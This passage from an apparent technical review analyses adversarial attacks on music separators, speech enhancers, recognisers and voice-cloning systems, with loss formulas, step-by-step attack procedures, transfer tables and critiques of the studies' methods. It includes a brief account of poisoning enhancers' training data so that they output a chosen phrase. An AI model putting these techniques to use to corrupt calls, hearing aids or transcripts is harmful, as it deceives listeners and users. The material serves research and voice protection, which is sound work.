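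The bass was almost unaffected, while the "other" category, which includes guitars and keyboards, lost 3.19 dB with Demucs. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that instruments are affected more when they share frequencies with the vocals. This fits the order of the results but doesn't explain why the damage spread so much further in Demucs.

The design of the models may explain that. According to Solovyev and colleagues, Open-Unmix uses an independent network for each source, so noise computed to disrupt the vocal network need not affect the others. Demucs produces all four outputs with one network, so a disturbance in its shared layers can affect all four.

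A musician who wants to stop people from sampling the bass line therefore can't rely on an attack on the vocals, and would have to include the bass output in the attack's loss. The effect on karaoke depends on how the program makes the backing track. If it subtracts the extracted vocals from the song, every error in the vocals carries over to the backing track at the same strength. If it adds up the other three outputs, much less of the damage carries over.

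### How far the separator amplifies the noise

A rough calculation shows how strongly Demucs responded to the noise. It is simplified, because it treats the medians as if they described a single song. It also assumes that the vocals hold a quarter of the song's power, that their SDR is 6 dB before the attack, and that the new error is uncorrelated with the old one, so that their powers add up. With the power of the whole song set to 1:

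1. The vocals have a power of 0.25. An SDR of 6 dB means that the error has about a quarter of that, or 0.0628.
2. A loss of 5.83 dB leaves an SDR of 0.17 dB, which corresponds to an error of 0.2404.
3. The attack therefore added an error of 0.2404 − 0.0628 = 0.1776.
4. Noise 37.08 dB below the music has a power of 0.000196.
5. The added error is 0.1776 / 0.000196 ≈ 900 times as powerful as the noise, or 30 times its amplitude.

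The same calculation for Open-Unmix gives about 270 times the power and 16 times the amplitude. As a check, adding the noise directly to the output should cause a loss of 0.01 dB under these assumptions, and the measured losses were between 0.01 and 0.04 dB.

The result depends on how loud the vocals are in the song. If the vocals hold only a tenth of the song's power, the factor for Demucs falls to about 360 in power, or 19 in amplitude. That would still be large for a model that mostly lets some sounds through and turns others down.

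In the example, the attacked vocals have an SDR of 0.17 dB, about the same as the 0 dB for silence, but they aren't silent. A missing voice and a voice overlaid with errors nearly as loud as the voice itself have about the same SDR, so a tester also has to check what the damaged output contains.

### Why the damage sounds like music

Takahashi and colleagues heard parts of the voice missing from the separated vocals, or other instruments leaking in, rather than the loud hiss that "amplified" might suggest. Their loss doesn't favour this kind of damage, because it rewards any large change in the output, including artificial noise.

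In a separator that uses masks, a mask can let the snare drum through or cut out a vowel, but it can hardly create a new sound. Adversarial noise causes large errors by changing the mask, so the errors consist of music.

Demucs and MDenseNet estimate the sources directly, without an explicit mask, but they failed in the same way. The team hypothesizes that such networks learn a masking strategy internally. A weaker explanation would also fit, that the networks may have learned only to pass on parts of their input, by whatever means, because the correct output was always part of the input during training.

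The evidence for the hypothesis comes from listening to the outputs. A more direct test would be to divide the attacked output by the mixture in each time-frequency cell. If the network behaves like a mask, the ratios should mostly lie between 0 and 1 and the phase should match the mixture's. Sound in cells where the mixture is nearly silent would count against the hypothesis.

The squared error also tends to favour leakage over missing vocals. In the example above, muting the vocals completely gives an error of 0.25, whereas leaving all the instruments in gives 0.75. When Schwarzer and colleagues attacked speech denoisers with a squared-error loss, they also often got outputs with the background left in.

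Gaps in the vocals and leaks from other instruments matter differently to a musician. Vocals with gaps are hard to use in a remix, but they may still contain enough intact phrases to clone the voice. Leaked drums spoil the whole recording, though a second separator might remove them. SDR combines both kinds of damage in one number, while Solovyev and colleagues describe separate measures for each. "Fullness" falls when parts of the source are missing or too quiet, and "bleedless" falls when other instruments leak in. Their open toolkit computes both by default, so a new test of an attack could easily report them.

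### Amicable perturbations

The same method can also improve a separation. Takahashi and Mitsufuji call the result an amicable perturbation and compute it by minimising

‖f(x + δ) − y‖² + λ · C(δ).

The noise now brings the separator's output closer to the true sources y. Only someone who has the separate tracks, such as the song's producer, can compute this noise. A producer could release a song that sounds normal but separates unusually well in a particular karaoke or remixing program, without any changes to the program. Earlier methods with the same aim hid extra information in the song or sent it alongside, and needed separators designed to read it.

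The zero gradient is no longer a problem, because the separator's output for the original song differs from the true sources.

Takahashi and Mitsufuji report an average improvement of 2.23 dB. In their scores for a version of Open-Unmix, the average SDR of the four sources rose from 5.24 to 7.21 dB, a slightly smaller improvement of 1.97 dB. This reduces the error power by a little over a third. The improvement was almost unchanged after MP3 compression at 256 kilobits per second and fell to 1.57 dB at 128 kilobits per second.

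The noise mostly helped the model it was computed for. Demucs gained only 0.07 dB on average. A second version of Open-Unmix, which its developers trained on a compressed copy of the same songs, gained 0.90 dB.

A single perturbation can help one separator and harm another. The producer adds the two models' losses, giving one a negative weight. With this method, the average SDR of Open-Unmix rose by 1.62 dB, while that of a version of Demucs trained on extra data fell by 6.21 dB, to 0.35 dB. A record label could use this to make its songs separate well in a licensed program and badly in a rival one.

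The experiment suggests that a song that defeats one separator may be easier than the original to separate with another, so a test of any claimed protection has to cover the programs that people would use. A cloner can also try several of them and keep the best result.

Harmful noise worsened the output much more than helpful noise improved it, probably because an improvement can at most remove the existing error, but damage has no such limit. Takahashi and Mitsufuji had also expected helpful noise to be harder to find, since it has to move the output towards one particular recording, while harmful noise can move it anywhere else.

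### Separators since 2019

Music separation has improved a lot since these attacks. In the follow-up's tests, the original Demucs scored 6.71 dB on vocals. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Music Source Separation with Band-Split RoPE Transformer*, introduced BS-RoFormer, which reached 10.7 dB when trained only on MUSDB18 and 12.7 dB with extra songs. Zhu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *The SJTU X-LANCE Lab System for MSR Challenge 2025*, still describe BS-RoFormer as the state of the art.

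No published work appears to have tested an adversarial attack on BS-RoFormer or any other music separator from 2024 to 2026. *MAIA* (2025), which attacks programs that analyse music, describes the music domain as "comparatively underexplored". The closest recent tests are on speech denoisers. It is therefore unknown whether a musician could disrupt a current separator with inaudible noise, even with full access to its weights.

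#### The same loss in decibels would mean something different

A cleaner output loses more decibels for the same added error, so a comparison between old and new separators should also report the SDR that remains after the attack, or the power of the added error. Solovyev and colleagues report a vocal SDR of 12.33 dB for one version of BS-RoFormer. If an attack lowered it by 5.83 dB, as with Demucs, the noise would be amplified about 210 times in power under the assumptions of the earlier example, compared with 900 times for Demucs. If BS-RoFormer amplified the noise as much as Demucs did, it would lose about 11 dB.

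#### What the design of BS-RoFormer suggests

BS-RoFormer multiplies the mixture's spectrogram by an explicit mask of complex numbers, which can change both the loudness and the phase of each cell. An attack would therefore most likely cause leaked instruments or missing vocals, and this prediction doesn't depend on the hypothesis of an internal mask. But the mask's weights aren't limited to values between 0 and 1, so the model could also amplify a faint sound into a new artefact.

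In the version that Lu and colleagues entered in a 2023 competition, separate models extracted the vocals, bass and drums. Subtracting these from the song gave the "other" track. An attack on the vocal model need not affect the bass or drums, but all the error it caused in the vocals would pass into the "other" track.

Many users also run a separator several times and average the results. The toolkit of Solovyev and colleagues can process the song as it is, with the stereo channels swapped, and with the waveform inverted. If the adversarial noise caused an error in only one of these three runs, averaging would cut the power of that error to a ninth. An attacker would have to account for all three runs when searching for the noise, and a tester who leaves them out may overestimate how well the attack works.

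Zhu and colleagues found that separators are sensitive to broadband noise, so they remove noise from the song before separating it. Some current systems therefore alter the song before the separator receives it. Sensitivity to broadband noise doesn't show that the models are vulnerable to adversarial noise, which is much quieter and has a different structure.

A test of current models could use the four compared in *Beyond SDR* (2026), a study of how separation affects rhythm: Spleeter, HTDemucs, BS-RoFormer and SCNet-XL, which date from 2019 to 2024. BS-RoFormer and SCNet-XL score almost the same on drums (11.6 and 11.5 dB), but of the two, only BS-RoFormer relies on attention. If one proved much easier to attack than the other, a difference in general quality would probably not be the reason. The comparison between Demucs and Open-Unmix lacked this kind of control.

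#### Separators that generate their output

Some newer models generate the wanted source from random noise, step by step. *Music Source Separation via Stem Discovery* (Kallinen, Moliner and colleagues, 2026) describes one with about 2.2 billion parameters that takes 32 steps. It has no mask to limit its output to sounds in the mixture, so an attack might make it produce a voice or instrument that isn't in the song. Listeners noticed artefacts from the model's audio encoding even without an attack, so a test of an attack needs unaltered songs as a control.

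This model also receives a list of 128 numbers that describes the sound to extract. A second network generates the list from the song. An attacker could try to alter the list so that the separator cleanly extracts the wrong instrument, much as someone protecting speech alters a speaker embedding to produce the wrong voice.

The random start also complicates the original attack. Two separations of the same song now differ slightly even when the attacker has changed nothing. The attacker can fix the random numbers while computing the noise, but the person separating the song will use different ones. A tester should therefore repeat the separation with several random starts and compare the damage with the normal variation between runs.

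## Attacking speech separation and speech enhancement

Speech separators and enhancers usually run automatically. A calling program runs one before playing a voice, a hearing aid runs one all day, and a voice assistant may run one before transcribing a command. An attacker can target them to mislead the recogniser that receives the cleaned speech, make the speech unintelligible, or replace its words. So far, replacing the words has taken much louder noise than making the speech unintelligible.

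### Misleading the recogniser behind a separator

In *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Separation Systems*, Trinh, Moh and Moh (2022) attacked a system in which ConvTasNet separates a recording of two people talking at once and a speech recogniser then transcribes each voice. They added noise to the mixture so that the recogniser gave both voices similar transcripts, although a listener could clearly hear the two people saying different things.

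Separation quality fell by only 0.34 dB, but the word error rate rose from 4.22% to 64.07% for the recogniser Wav2Vec 2.0 and from 10% to 84.55% for a second recogniser, Speech2Text. The transcripts also moved closer to the attackers' target text. The character error rate against that text, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words, fell from 113% to 24.77%.

A separated voice can have a good SDR and still be transcribed wrongly, because a decibel score compares only the total power of the error with that of the voice. Suppose the SDR was 15 dB before the attack. A loss of 0.34 dB means that the power of the error grew by about 8% (10^0.034 ≈ 1.08), so the new error is about 26 dB below the voice. That is more than enough to attack a recogniser. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) made Whisper transcribe sentences of their choice with noise 35 to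 45 dB below the speech, and an error 26 dB below has about eight times the power of the loudest of that noise. An SDR score therefore can't show that a separator is safe to use with a recogniser, and a test of such a system has to include the transcripts.

Aiming for the same transcript twice also means that the order of the separator's outputs doesn't matter.

The attack's average of one wrong character in four would often fail Carlini and Wagner's test, which accepts only an exact match. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that it is unclear how audible the noise has to be for the attack to work.

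### Making speech unintelligible

#### Steering the output towards silence

An enhancer in front of a recogniser can also get in an attacker's way, because it may remove noise that was meant for the recogniser. This was the starting point for Dong, Yan and Wang (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Protect Your Privacy on Speech Enhancement System*. They wanted to stop phone apps from transcribing overheard conversations, so they attacked the enhancer itself. Their main method minimises

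MSE(x′, x) + α · ‖f(x′) − s‖,

where MSE is the mean squared error, x the noisy recording, x′ the altered one, f the enhancer and s a silent clip. The first term keeps the change small, and the second pulls the enhanced speech towards silence.

The team tested two enhancers, MetricGAN+ and SEGAN, on speech in traffic and street noise. The noise ranged from 8 dB quieter than the speech to 8 dB louder. The word error rate after enhancement reached 89%, but recognisers make many mistakes on such recordings even without an attack, so the increase is more informative than the rate itself. Projected gradient descent raised the rate by 58 percentage points for MetricGAN+ and 53 for SEGAN. The method in the formula worked well on MetricGAN+ but poorly on SEGAN, where the search converged too early.

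Dong and colleagues also measure how much the enhancer magnifies the perturbation and report values above 1.44. Their measure is the logarithm of the change in the output divided by the logarithm of the change in the input, so it depends on the volume and can't be read as an amplification factor. If the output changes by 100 and the input by 10, the ratio is 2. If everything is ten times as loud, the changes are 1,000 and 100 and the ratio is 1.5, although the enhancer still magnifies the change tenfold.

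Researchers disagree about whether people could hear the noise. Dong and colleagues call it almost imperceptible but didn't report a listening test. Schwarzer and colleagues judged it perceptible, based on the one audio example published online and on the type of limit used, which caps the change to each waveform sample but doesn't account for masking.

#### Lowering an intelligibility score

Schwarzer and colleagues set out to do the same damage with noise that nobody would notice. With full access to the denoiser, their attack works as follows:

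1. Compute the masking threshold of the noisy recording and lower it by 12 dB.
2. Run the altered recording through the denoiser and compute the STOI score of the output against the clean speech.
3. Adjust the noise to lower this score.
4. Wherever the noise exceeds its limit in a cell of the spectrogram, scale it down to the limit and keep its phase. Noise that is 6 dB too loud, for example, loses half its amplitude.
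5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, up to thousands of times, and keep the version with the lowest score.

The threshold in step 1 also accounts for masking over time. A loud syllable hides faint sounds for up to a tenth of a second after it and for a much shorter time before it. When the team ignored this effect in a test on one recording, they had to raise the limit by 3.6 dB to do the same damage.

They attacked four denoisers in a range of conditions, with 20 recordings in each. The table shows one condition, quiet background noise with room echo, after 5,000 steps. Each figure is the output's STOI score minus the input's, so a positive number means the denoiser made the speech clearer.

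| Denoiser | Output | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullSubNet+ | mask | +0.035 | −0.338 |
| FRCRN | mask | +0.057 | −1.034 |
| Demucs | waveform | +0.031 | −1.082 |
| MP-SENet | mask | +0.036 | −1.258 |

STOI normally lies between 0 and 1, but it can be negative because it is an average of correlations. The input can't score above 1, so a drop of 1.258 puts MP-SENet's average score below −0.25. A negative score means that the output's energy tends to rise where the speech's energy falls. Speech that scores 0 is already unintelligible, so the differences between the last three denoisers may be inaudible. FullSubNet+ did better, but its gradients were unstable, which hinders this kind of search but doesn't make the model safe.

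Using a mask didn't protect three of the four denoisers, probably because turning the wrong parts of a voice up or down is enough to make it unintelligible.

The attack also worked on nearly clean speech, with background noise 70 dB below the voice and no echo. The speech itself can hide the perturbation, although Schwarzer and colleagues had expected little room for an attack in these conditions. The exact limit mattered most here, because noise and echo, when present, also help hide the perturbation. They write that earlier attacks on image denoisers, by comparison, had at best produced slightly noisy pictures.

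#### What listeners heard

In the listening study, 15 audio and multimedia researchers each transcribed 18 five-second clips of speech made up of common English words: six altered recordings, six denoised recordings without an attack and six denoised recordings with one. The study left out FullSubNet+ and used a stricter limit, with the noise at least 16 dB below the masking threshold.

Listeners understood almost none of the words in the attacked outputs but could follow the other two kinds of recording reasonably well. Allowing for chance differences between listeners and clips, accuracy was at least 46 percentage points lower on the attacked outputs than on either of the others. The altered recordings were therefore intelligible until the denoiser processed them.

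In the ABX test, listeners correctly matched a clip to its original or altered version in 59% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. The difference was not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that the noise was inaudible. If listeners heard the noise in some trials and guessed in the rest, a score of 59% implies that they heard it in about one trial in five. The test used only 12 pairs of clips, and the team acknowledges that a less conservative statistical test might have shown a significant difference. The noise in the main experiments could also be 4 dB louder than in this study, so it may have been easier to hear.

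59% is still a good result for a saboteur, because the listeners were audio professionals who could compare each clip with the original, which a person on a phone call can't do.

### Replacing the words

A traditional noise filter can make speech worse but can hardly change its meaning. Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann argue in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* that modern enhancers differ because they can modify a recording much more freely. Some already change the words by accident. *AuraSE* (2026) describes "hallucination" in generative enhancers, meaning fluent output with altered words or speaker identity. A test of a targeted attack on such a model therefore needs to count the wrong words that appear without an attack.

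Dong and colleagues tried a targeted attack on MetricGAN+ by replacing the silent clip in their loss with a sentence spoken by someone else. In an example from *Adversarial Privacy Protection on Speech Enhancement* (2022), an earlier version of the work, the speaker said "he claimed his insurance company contested the damages not the restaurant". After the attack and enhancement, a recogniser transcribed the exact target sentence, "we have to look at everything before we make any final decision". Over many recordings, the average word error rate against the target was as low as 33.75%.

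#### Squared error with two limits

Makarov and colleagues also use squared error, but they limit the noise in two ways. Their attack pulls the enhancer's output for a noisy recording towards a clean recording of the attacker's sentence, of about the same length. In every cell of the spectrogram it computes the room left for noise,

Φ = max(H − D + λ, 0),

where H is the masking threshold, D the current level of the noise and λ a tolerance, all in decibels. The attack rescales Φ to between 0 and 1 and multiplies the gradient by it, so the noise grows fastest where there is most room. After each step, it scales down the whole perturbation if its total energy exceeds a second limit. It repeats this 150 times.

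The first limit is soft. When a cell has no room left for noise, its gradient becomes zero and the noise stops growing, but if the last step went too far, the noise stays above the limit. The clipping that Schwarzer and colleagues use brings it back down.

The team attacked two enhancers with almost the same network, one that outputs the clean spectrogram directly and one that predicts a mask. A diffusion model in the same study was harder to control. They used 100 random pairs of recordings and had five versions of Whisper transcribe the results. The table shows the word error rate against the attacker's sentence, where a low value means the attack succeeded. It also shows how much quieter the adversarial noise was than the noisy recording. The energy limit is the same in every row.

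| Tolerance above the masking threshold | Direct output: word error rate | Direct output: noise below recording | Mask: word error rate | Mask: noise below recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold not used | 15% | 8.2 dB | – | – |
| 40 dB | 20% | 10.0 dB | 23% | 10.4 dB |
| 20 dB | 20% | 12.9 dB | 23% | 12.9 dB |
| 10 dB | 49% | 12.1 dB | – | – |
| 0 dB | 137% | 7.9 dB | 134% | 8.5 dB |

Without any limit, the word error rate for the direct model was 2%, but the noise was louder than the recording. With a tolerance of 20 dB, a tighter energy limit made the noise quieter but weakened the attack. When the noise was 21 dB below the recording, the word error rate was 45%. At 32 dB below, it was 117%, and the attack failed completely. Olivier and Raj's attack on Whisper succeeded with even quieter noise.

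The most useful setting was a tolerance of 20 dB, with the added noise about 13 dB below the recording, or about 5% of its power. Relative to the sound it is added to, this noise has some 160 to 1,600 times as much power as in the attack on Whisper. The recordings already contained background noise, often louder than this, which makes the added noise less noticeable. But it still affected the sound. Compared with the originals, the altered recordings scored 3.19 on POLQA, a formula that rates quality from 1 to just under 5.

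#### A tolerance of zero was not quieter

The bottom row of the table doesn't fit Makarov and colleagues' description of the tolerance as a trade-off between strength and audibility. Lowering the tolerance from 20 dB to 0 dB made the attack fail, but it also made the noise 5 dB louder and lowered the POLQA score from 3.19 to 2.55.

The energy limit probably explains this. With a tolerance of 0 dB, the noise was about as loud as with no threshold, which suggests that the search used up its full energy allowance. With 20 dB, it used much less of it. When the gate blocks most of the useful changes, the search may keep adding energy to the few cells that are still open, where it has little effect. The failure at 0 dB may therefore be partly due to this search method, and a better one might achieve more with the same tolerance.

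#### A few failures may dominate the average

The average word error rate of 20% has a standard deviation of 102 percentage points. Because an error rate can't be negative, a spread this large means that a few very high values pull up the average. For example, 99 attacks with an error rate of 10% and one with 1,000% would produce figures close to these. A recogniser can reach such a high rate if it repeats a phrase over and over. The typical attack was therefore probably more successful, with an error rate below 20%, and the median would have shown this better.

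The small difference between the two models, 20% against 23%, is uncertain for the same reason. The mask model was also slightly harder to attack by other measures. Its output had a predicted quality of 2.19 out of 5, compared with 2.54 for the direct model.

A possible reason is the mask's limited gain. The real and imaginary parts of each weight lie between −2 and 2, so the mask can increase a cell's amplitude by a factor of at most 2√2, or 9 dB. If the target sentence needs a loud vowel where the recording has a pause, the sound for it must already be in the recording or come from the perturbation. Background noise supplies such sound, so mask models may be harder to attack this way when the recording is clean.

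### Do targeted attacks on enhancers work?

In the targeted attacks by Schwarzer and colleagues, listeners could barely make out the target sentence, even when the output's STOI score against it was above 0.5. Only targets by the same speaker worked even this well, while synthetic speech and real sentences by other speakers were ineffective. Makarov and colleagues, however, report outputs that Whisper mostly transcribed as the target, even though randomly pairing speech from six speakers must have produced many pairs with different voices.

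The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Schwarzer and colleagues | Makarov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four published denoisers | Enhancers trained for the study |
| Recordings | From nearly clean to noisy | Always noisy |
| Loss | STOI against the original minus STOI against the target | Squared error to the target |
| Noise limit | 12 dB below the masking threshold | Up to 40 dB above it, plus an energy limit |
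| Judge of the output | STOI and the team's own listening | Whisper and automatic quality scores |

The noise limit probably matters most. The successful attacks with a tolerance of 20 dB allowed noise 32 dB above Schwarzer and colleagues' limit, or 40 times the amplitude. At a tolerance of 0 dB, where the limits were closest, neither team could replace a sentence. No one has yet shown a convincing targeted attack on an enhancer using noise below the masking threshold.

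The STOI loss may also explain the failure, because an attack can reach a high STOI score without producing the target sentence. Whisper's transcripts are better evidence because the attack did not optimise them. A researcher could separate the two explanations by running the squared-error attack under the stricter limit on the same denoisers. If that attack also fails, the limit is the obstacle, and if it succeeds, the STOI loss was the problem.

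#### What a listening test would settle

A transcript by Whisper doesn't prove that a person would understand the sentence. With a tolerance of 20 dB, the direct model's output was of poor quality, scoring only 1.81 on POLQA against the target recording. Whisper may have used learned patterns of likely word sequences to fill gaps that a listener could not fill, or people might cope with the distortion just as well. Asking people who don't know the target to write down what they hear would settle this.

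Listeners should also hear the altered recording before enhancement. The simplest way to make an enhancer output a sentence is to add that sentence to the recording, loud enough for the enhancer to treat it as the main voice. Squared error doesn't rule this out, and the perturbation could contain a quiet copy of the target. Makarov and colleagues compare the altered recording with the original, which doesn't show whether the new sentence is audible in the altered version. Schwarzer and colleagues check how closely the altered input resembles the target, but only by STOI. A useful control would mix the target sentence into the original recording at the same level as the perturbation. If the enhancer then outputs the target just as often, the attack's success depends little on any adversarial weakness.

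Makarov and colleagues would have shown a serious risk for hearing aids and telephones if listeners understood the new sentence in the output and only the old one in the input. This would be true even if people could hear the added noise, because a little extra noise wouldn't arouse suspicion in a noisy street.

#### Why a sentence is harder to force on an enhancer than on a recogniser

An attacker targeting a speech recogniser can stop as soon as the target text is slightly more probable than any other. A speech enhancer has no such decision boundary, so the attacker has to gradually replace the old sentence with the new one across the whole waveform.

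Partial success can be misleading because the loss, here the squared error against the target, can fall a long way while the original sentence remains audible. Suppose the original and target sentences are unrelated and equally loud, each with a power of 1. At the start, the output is the original, and the error is 2. Muting the output would reduce the error to 1. An output with both sentences at half amplitude would reduce it to 0.5, a 75% drop from the start, but a listener would hear two people talking at once.

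The enhancer was also trained to preserve the speech in the recording, so the attacker has to overcome that training. Making the speech unintelligible is easier than replacing it with chosen words, because many different outputs would achieve it. A targeted attack has to remove the original words and produce the new ones intelligibly and in the right order.

If only a recogniser receives the enhanced speech, the attacker can avoid most of this work by computing the loss on the transcript, as in an attack on a recogniser. The waveform can then stay almost unchanged, as it did for Trinh and colleagues. Anyone testing robustness should therefore first establish whether a person or a program will use the output.

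An attacker who can tamper with the training data doesn't need to perturb the recording, as they would with an untampered model. In *Ouroboros*, Zhou, Huang and Yan (2026) replaced 10% of the training examples so that enhancers still cleaned noisy speech but returned silence when given clean speech. In a variant, the enhancers returned the phrase "this is a test" instead, which Whisper transcribed exactly in 84.15% of cases for the enhancer CMGAN and 46.24% for FlowSE. Enhancers of this kind can therefore output clear speech unrelated to the input, at least after such training.

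## When the model, the room or the coming words are unknown

Most of the results so far come from tests in which the attacker had both the model's weights and the finished recording. In practice, someone protecting a voice from cloning doesn't know which model the cloner will use, and someone attacking a live call doesn't know what the speaker will say next. If the sound is played in a room, the loudspeaker and echoes also change the perturbation.

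### Transfer between separators and between denoisers

Takahashi and colleagues used one music separator to compute noise and a different one to separate the altered songs. The noise was always about 37 dB below the music.

| Noise computed on | Song separated with | Loss of vocal SDR |
|---|---|---|
| Demucs | Demucs | 5.83 dB |
| Demucs | Demucs trained on extra data | 1.20 dB |
| Demucs | TasNet | 0.52 dB |
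| Demucs | Open-Unmix | 0.19 dB |
| Open-Unmix | Open-Unmix | 2.66 dB |
| Open-Unmix | Demucs | 0.33 dB |

Noise generated using Demucs did more harm to models that resemble it. TasNet also applies convolutional layers to the waveform, whereas Open-Unmix works on spectrograms. But even a Demucs retrained with different weights was harmed much less than the original. Assuming all the separators start from the same SDR, the noise added about 11% as much error power to the retrained Demucs as to the original, and less than 2% as much to Open-Unmix. Some of this smaller effect may not be adversarial, since any faint noise could lower a separator's SDR by a fraction of a decibel. A control with random noise at the same level would show how much.

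Schwarzer and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their four speech denoisers and found that the attacks did not transfer. White-box attacks had made the output 0.49 to 1.25 STOI points less intelligible than the input. When the team computed the noise on a different denoiser, the output was 0.03 to 0.08 points more intelligible than the input, about as good as without an attack. The noise did not transfer even between three published versions of Demucs.

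To make the attacker's task easier, the team then computed the noise on two versions of Demucs together, tested it on the third and raised the noise limit by 12 dB, up to the masking threshold. The speech sounded somewhat worse, especially with background noise and echo, but listeners could still have understood it. Dong and colleagues had reported that their perturbations transferred between enhancers, but Schwarzer and colleagues judged that noise audible. An attacker may therefore be unable to disrupt an unknown model without adding noise that listeners can hear.

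Weak transfer makes it harder for musicians to stop people from separating their songs. It helps users of closed denoisers, but anyone can compute a white-box attack on an open one.

### Transfer between voice converters

Perturbations that protect a voice have transferred much better. Huang and colleagues used a retrained copy of AdaIN-VC as a surrogate and, for AUTOVC, a new speaker encoder with a similar architecture. With these surrogates instead of the real models, the share of votes that the clone was definitely a different speaker fell from 58% to 41% for AdaIN-VC and from 68% to 54% for AUTOVC. The AUTOVC figures are less reliable, as explained earlier.

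Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *VSMask*, tested transfer between three quite different cloning systems: AdaIN-VC, AUTOVC and the text-to-speech system SV2TTS. A verifier accepted around 90% or more of the clones made from unprotected speech. When the protection was made using one system and the clone using another, it accepted between 0% and 15.2%. However, SV2TTS works with 16 kHz audio and the other two with 48 kHz, and AUTOVC couldn't produce good speech from 16 kHz recordings. Some clones may therefore have failed because of mismatched sampling rates rather than the perturbation.

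#### An ensemble of speaker encoders

Yu, Zhai and Zhang (2023), in *AntiFake*, set out to protect a voice without knowing the cloner's model. They assumed that good speaker encoders resemble each other, because all of them have to place recordings of one person close together and recordings of different people far apart. A perturbation that misleads several encoders should then have a good chance of misleading an unknown one. AntiFake works as follows:

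1. It picks recordings of five other speakers at random. The user rates how different each one sounds from their own voice, and AntiFake combines these ratings with the distances between embeddings to choose a target speaker.
2. It runs the user's altered recording through four speaker encoders with different architectures. Their embeddings range from 128 to 1,024 numbers.
3. For each encoder, it measures how far the recording still is from the target speaker.
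4. It adds up the four losses and the penalties for audible noise, adjusts the recording to lower the total, and returns to step 2.

Many encoders cut a recording into segments and combine the segments' embeddings. AntiFake therefore gives the most weight to the segments whose embeddings have moved least from the original. If three segments have moved by 1, 1 and 4 units, their weights are 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. With equal weights, one segment that had moved a long way could make the average movement large even if the other two had barely moved.

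A second version has no target speaker and pushes the embedding away from the original, up to a set distance. The distance is limited because an extreme embedding can make the cloning system output silence or whistling, which would alert the cloner.

The team made 60,000 clones from unprotected speech with five cloning systems and kept those that passed speaker verification and sounded like the speaker. AntiFake then prevented successful cloning in more than 95% of cases. This is only partly a test of transfer, because SV2TTS and YourTTS, two of the systems tested, use two of the four encoders in the ensemble. The best evidence of transfer is the result for ElevenLabs, a commercial service whose model the team couldn't inspect, though it applies to the service as it was in 2023.

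Ensembles are still in use. Zhang and colleagues built one into E2E-VGuard and tested it on 16 open speech synthesisers. They contrast ensembles with SafeSpeech and an earlier method called POP, which both target cloners who train a model on the protected recordings.

#### Perturbations whose parts work independently

SongBsAb, which protects both inputs of singing voice conversion, combines an ensemble with a second technique. Chen and colleagues base this technique on an earlier finding that a perturbation transfers poorly if its parts work only in combination.

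Suppose a perturbation changes two frames (short stretches) of a song. Either change alone lowers the similarity to the singer from 1 to 0.9, but together they lower it to 0. Almost all of the effect comes from the combination, which a different encoder may not respond to. With another perturbation, each change alone lowers the similarity to 0.5, and the two together lower it to 0. If the combination fails on a new encoder, each change may still lower the similarity on its own.

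The quantity to reduce is the interaction, averaged over the frames i:

I = d(all frames) − d(all except i) − d(only i),

where d is the drop in similarity when the protector alters those frames. The interaction is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the first perturbation and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the second.

SongBsAb divides a vocal into 200 frames and estimates the average from 32 randomly sampled frames. For each sampled frame, it runs the encoder on two versions of the vocal, one with only that frame unaltered and one with only that frame altered, and includes the result in the loss. With an ensemble, it averages the loss over all the encoders.

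Chen and colleagues' printed formula seems to have the wrong sign. It uses similarities instead of drops in similarity, which gives 0 + 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.8 for the first perturbation and 0 for the second. Minimising it would therefore favour the perturbation whose parts depend on each other. This may be more than a misprint, because the reported loss fell from 0 to −1.163 during the search. If the search did use this formula, the improvement in transfer has some other cause. It would be worth checking the published code before reusing the method.

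Chen and colleagues computed perturbations on eight identity encoders and five lyric encoders that none of the tested converters contain. Both techniques improved transfer, and combining them worked best. In the listening tests, 91% of answers attributed the converted voice to a different singer when the protector did not know the encoder, compared with 97% when the protector knew it and 39% without protection. Lyric protection weakened more when the encoder was unknown, with 56% of answers reporting unclear or changed words, compared with 71% when it was known and 7% without protection.

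Three of the five lyric encoders are small versions of Whisper, and Lora-SVC, the converter in most of these tests, contains a larger version. Some of the lyric results therefore measure transfer within one family of models. SongBsAb also transferred better than AntiFake, which Chen and colleagues say is partly because AntiFake has no encoder ensemble. AntiFake does have one, so they may have tested a reduced version.

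### Transfer between recognisers

Attacks on speech recognition can transfer, at least between related models. In a 2026 test, speech perturbed using Whisper-small made the much larger Whisper-large get about half the words wrong. But Schwarzer and colleagues found hardly any transfer between denoisers, even between versions of Demucs.

It is easier to make an unknown model output wrong words than an exact phrase, which requires the attack to cross many decision boundaries in the right direction. Pizarro and colleagues broke an exact-phrase attack on one version of Whisper just by changing the model's number format. Aiming at a phrase can still be useful when any error will do. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which targeted attacks on speech recognition caused errors on other models more reliably than untargeted ones, which is why SongBsAb pulls the lyrics towards other texts.

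SongBsAb's identity test is evidence that perturbations transfer to speaker verification, because all eight encoders are speaker recognition networks. People protecting their voices don't always want this transfer. The verifier in the VSMask tests, which wasn't used to compute the perturbation, accepted 98.8% of the original recordings but only 68.5% of the protected ones, so a voice login of that kind would reject the real speaker's protected speech almost a third of the time.

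An attacker can also target a voice login without relying on transfer, by sending it test recordings and learning from its responses. According to Wang and colleagues, an attack called FakeBob fooled speaker recognition systems without access to their weights, even when a loudspeaker played the recordings.

### Why voice protection may transfer better

AntiFake's assumption suggests an explanation. Most converters contain a speaker encoder, and these encoders may respond to similar features of a voice, while separators have no such common component. This is an inference, since no experiment isolates the encoder's effect. Sharing a task is clearly not enough, since the four denoisers shared both a task and similar training data. The small size of the embedding may matter more, because a network that describes any voice in a few hundred numbers has fewer ways to differ from others of its kind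 than one that produces a whole waveform.

The way researchers measure success could also explain much of the gap. A verifier has a threshold, so a perturbation can lose part of its strength and still count as fully successful. In one set of VSMask tests, the average similarity between clone and speaker fell from 0.595 to 0.077, and the threshold was 0.25. Two thirds of that drop would have brought the average down to the threshold. Attacks on separators are measured in decibels, so if the noise loses a third of its effect, the result directly reflects that loss.

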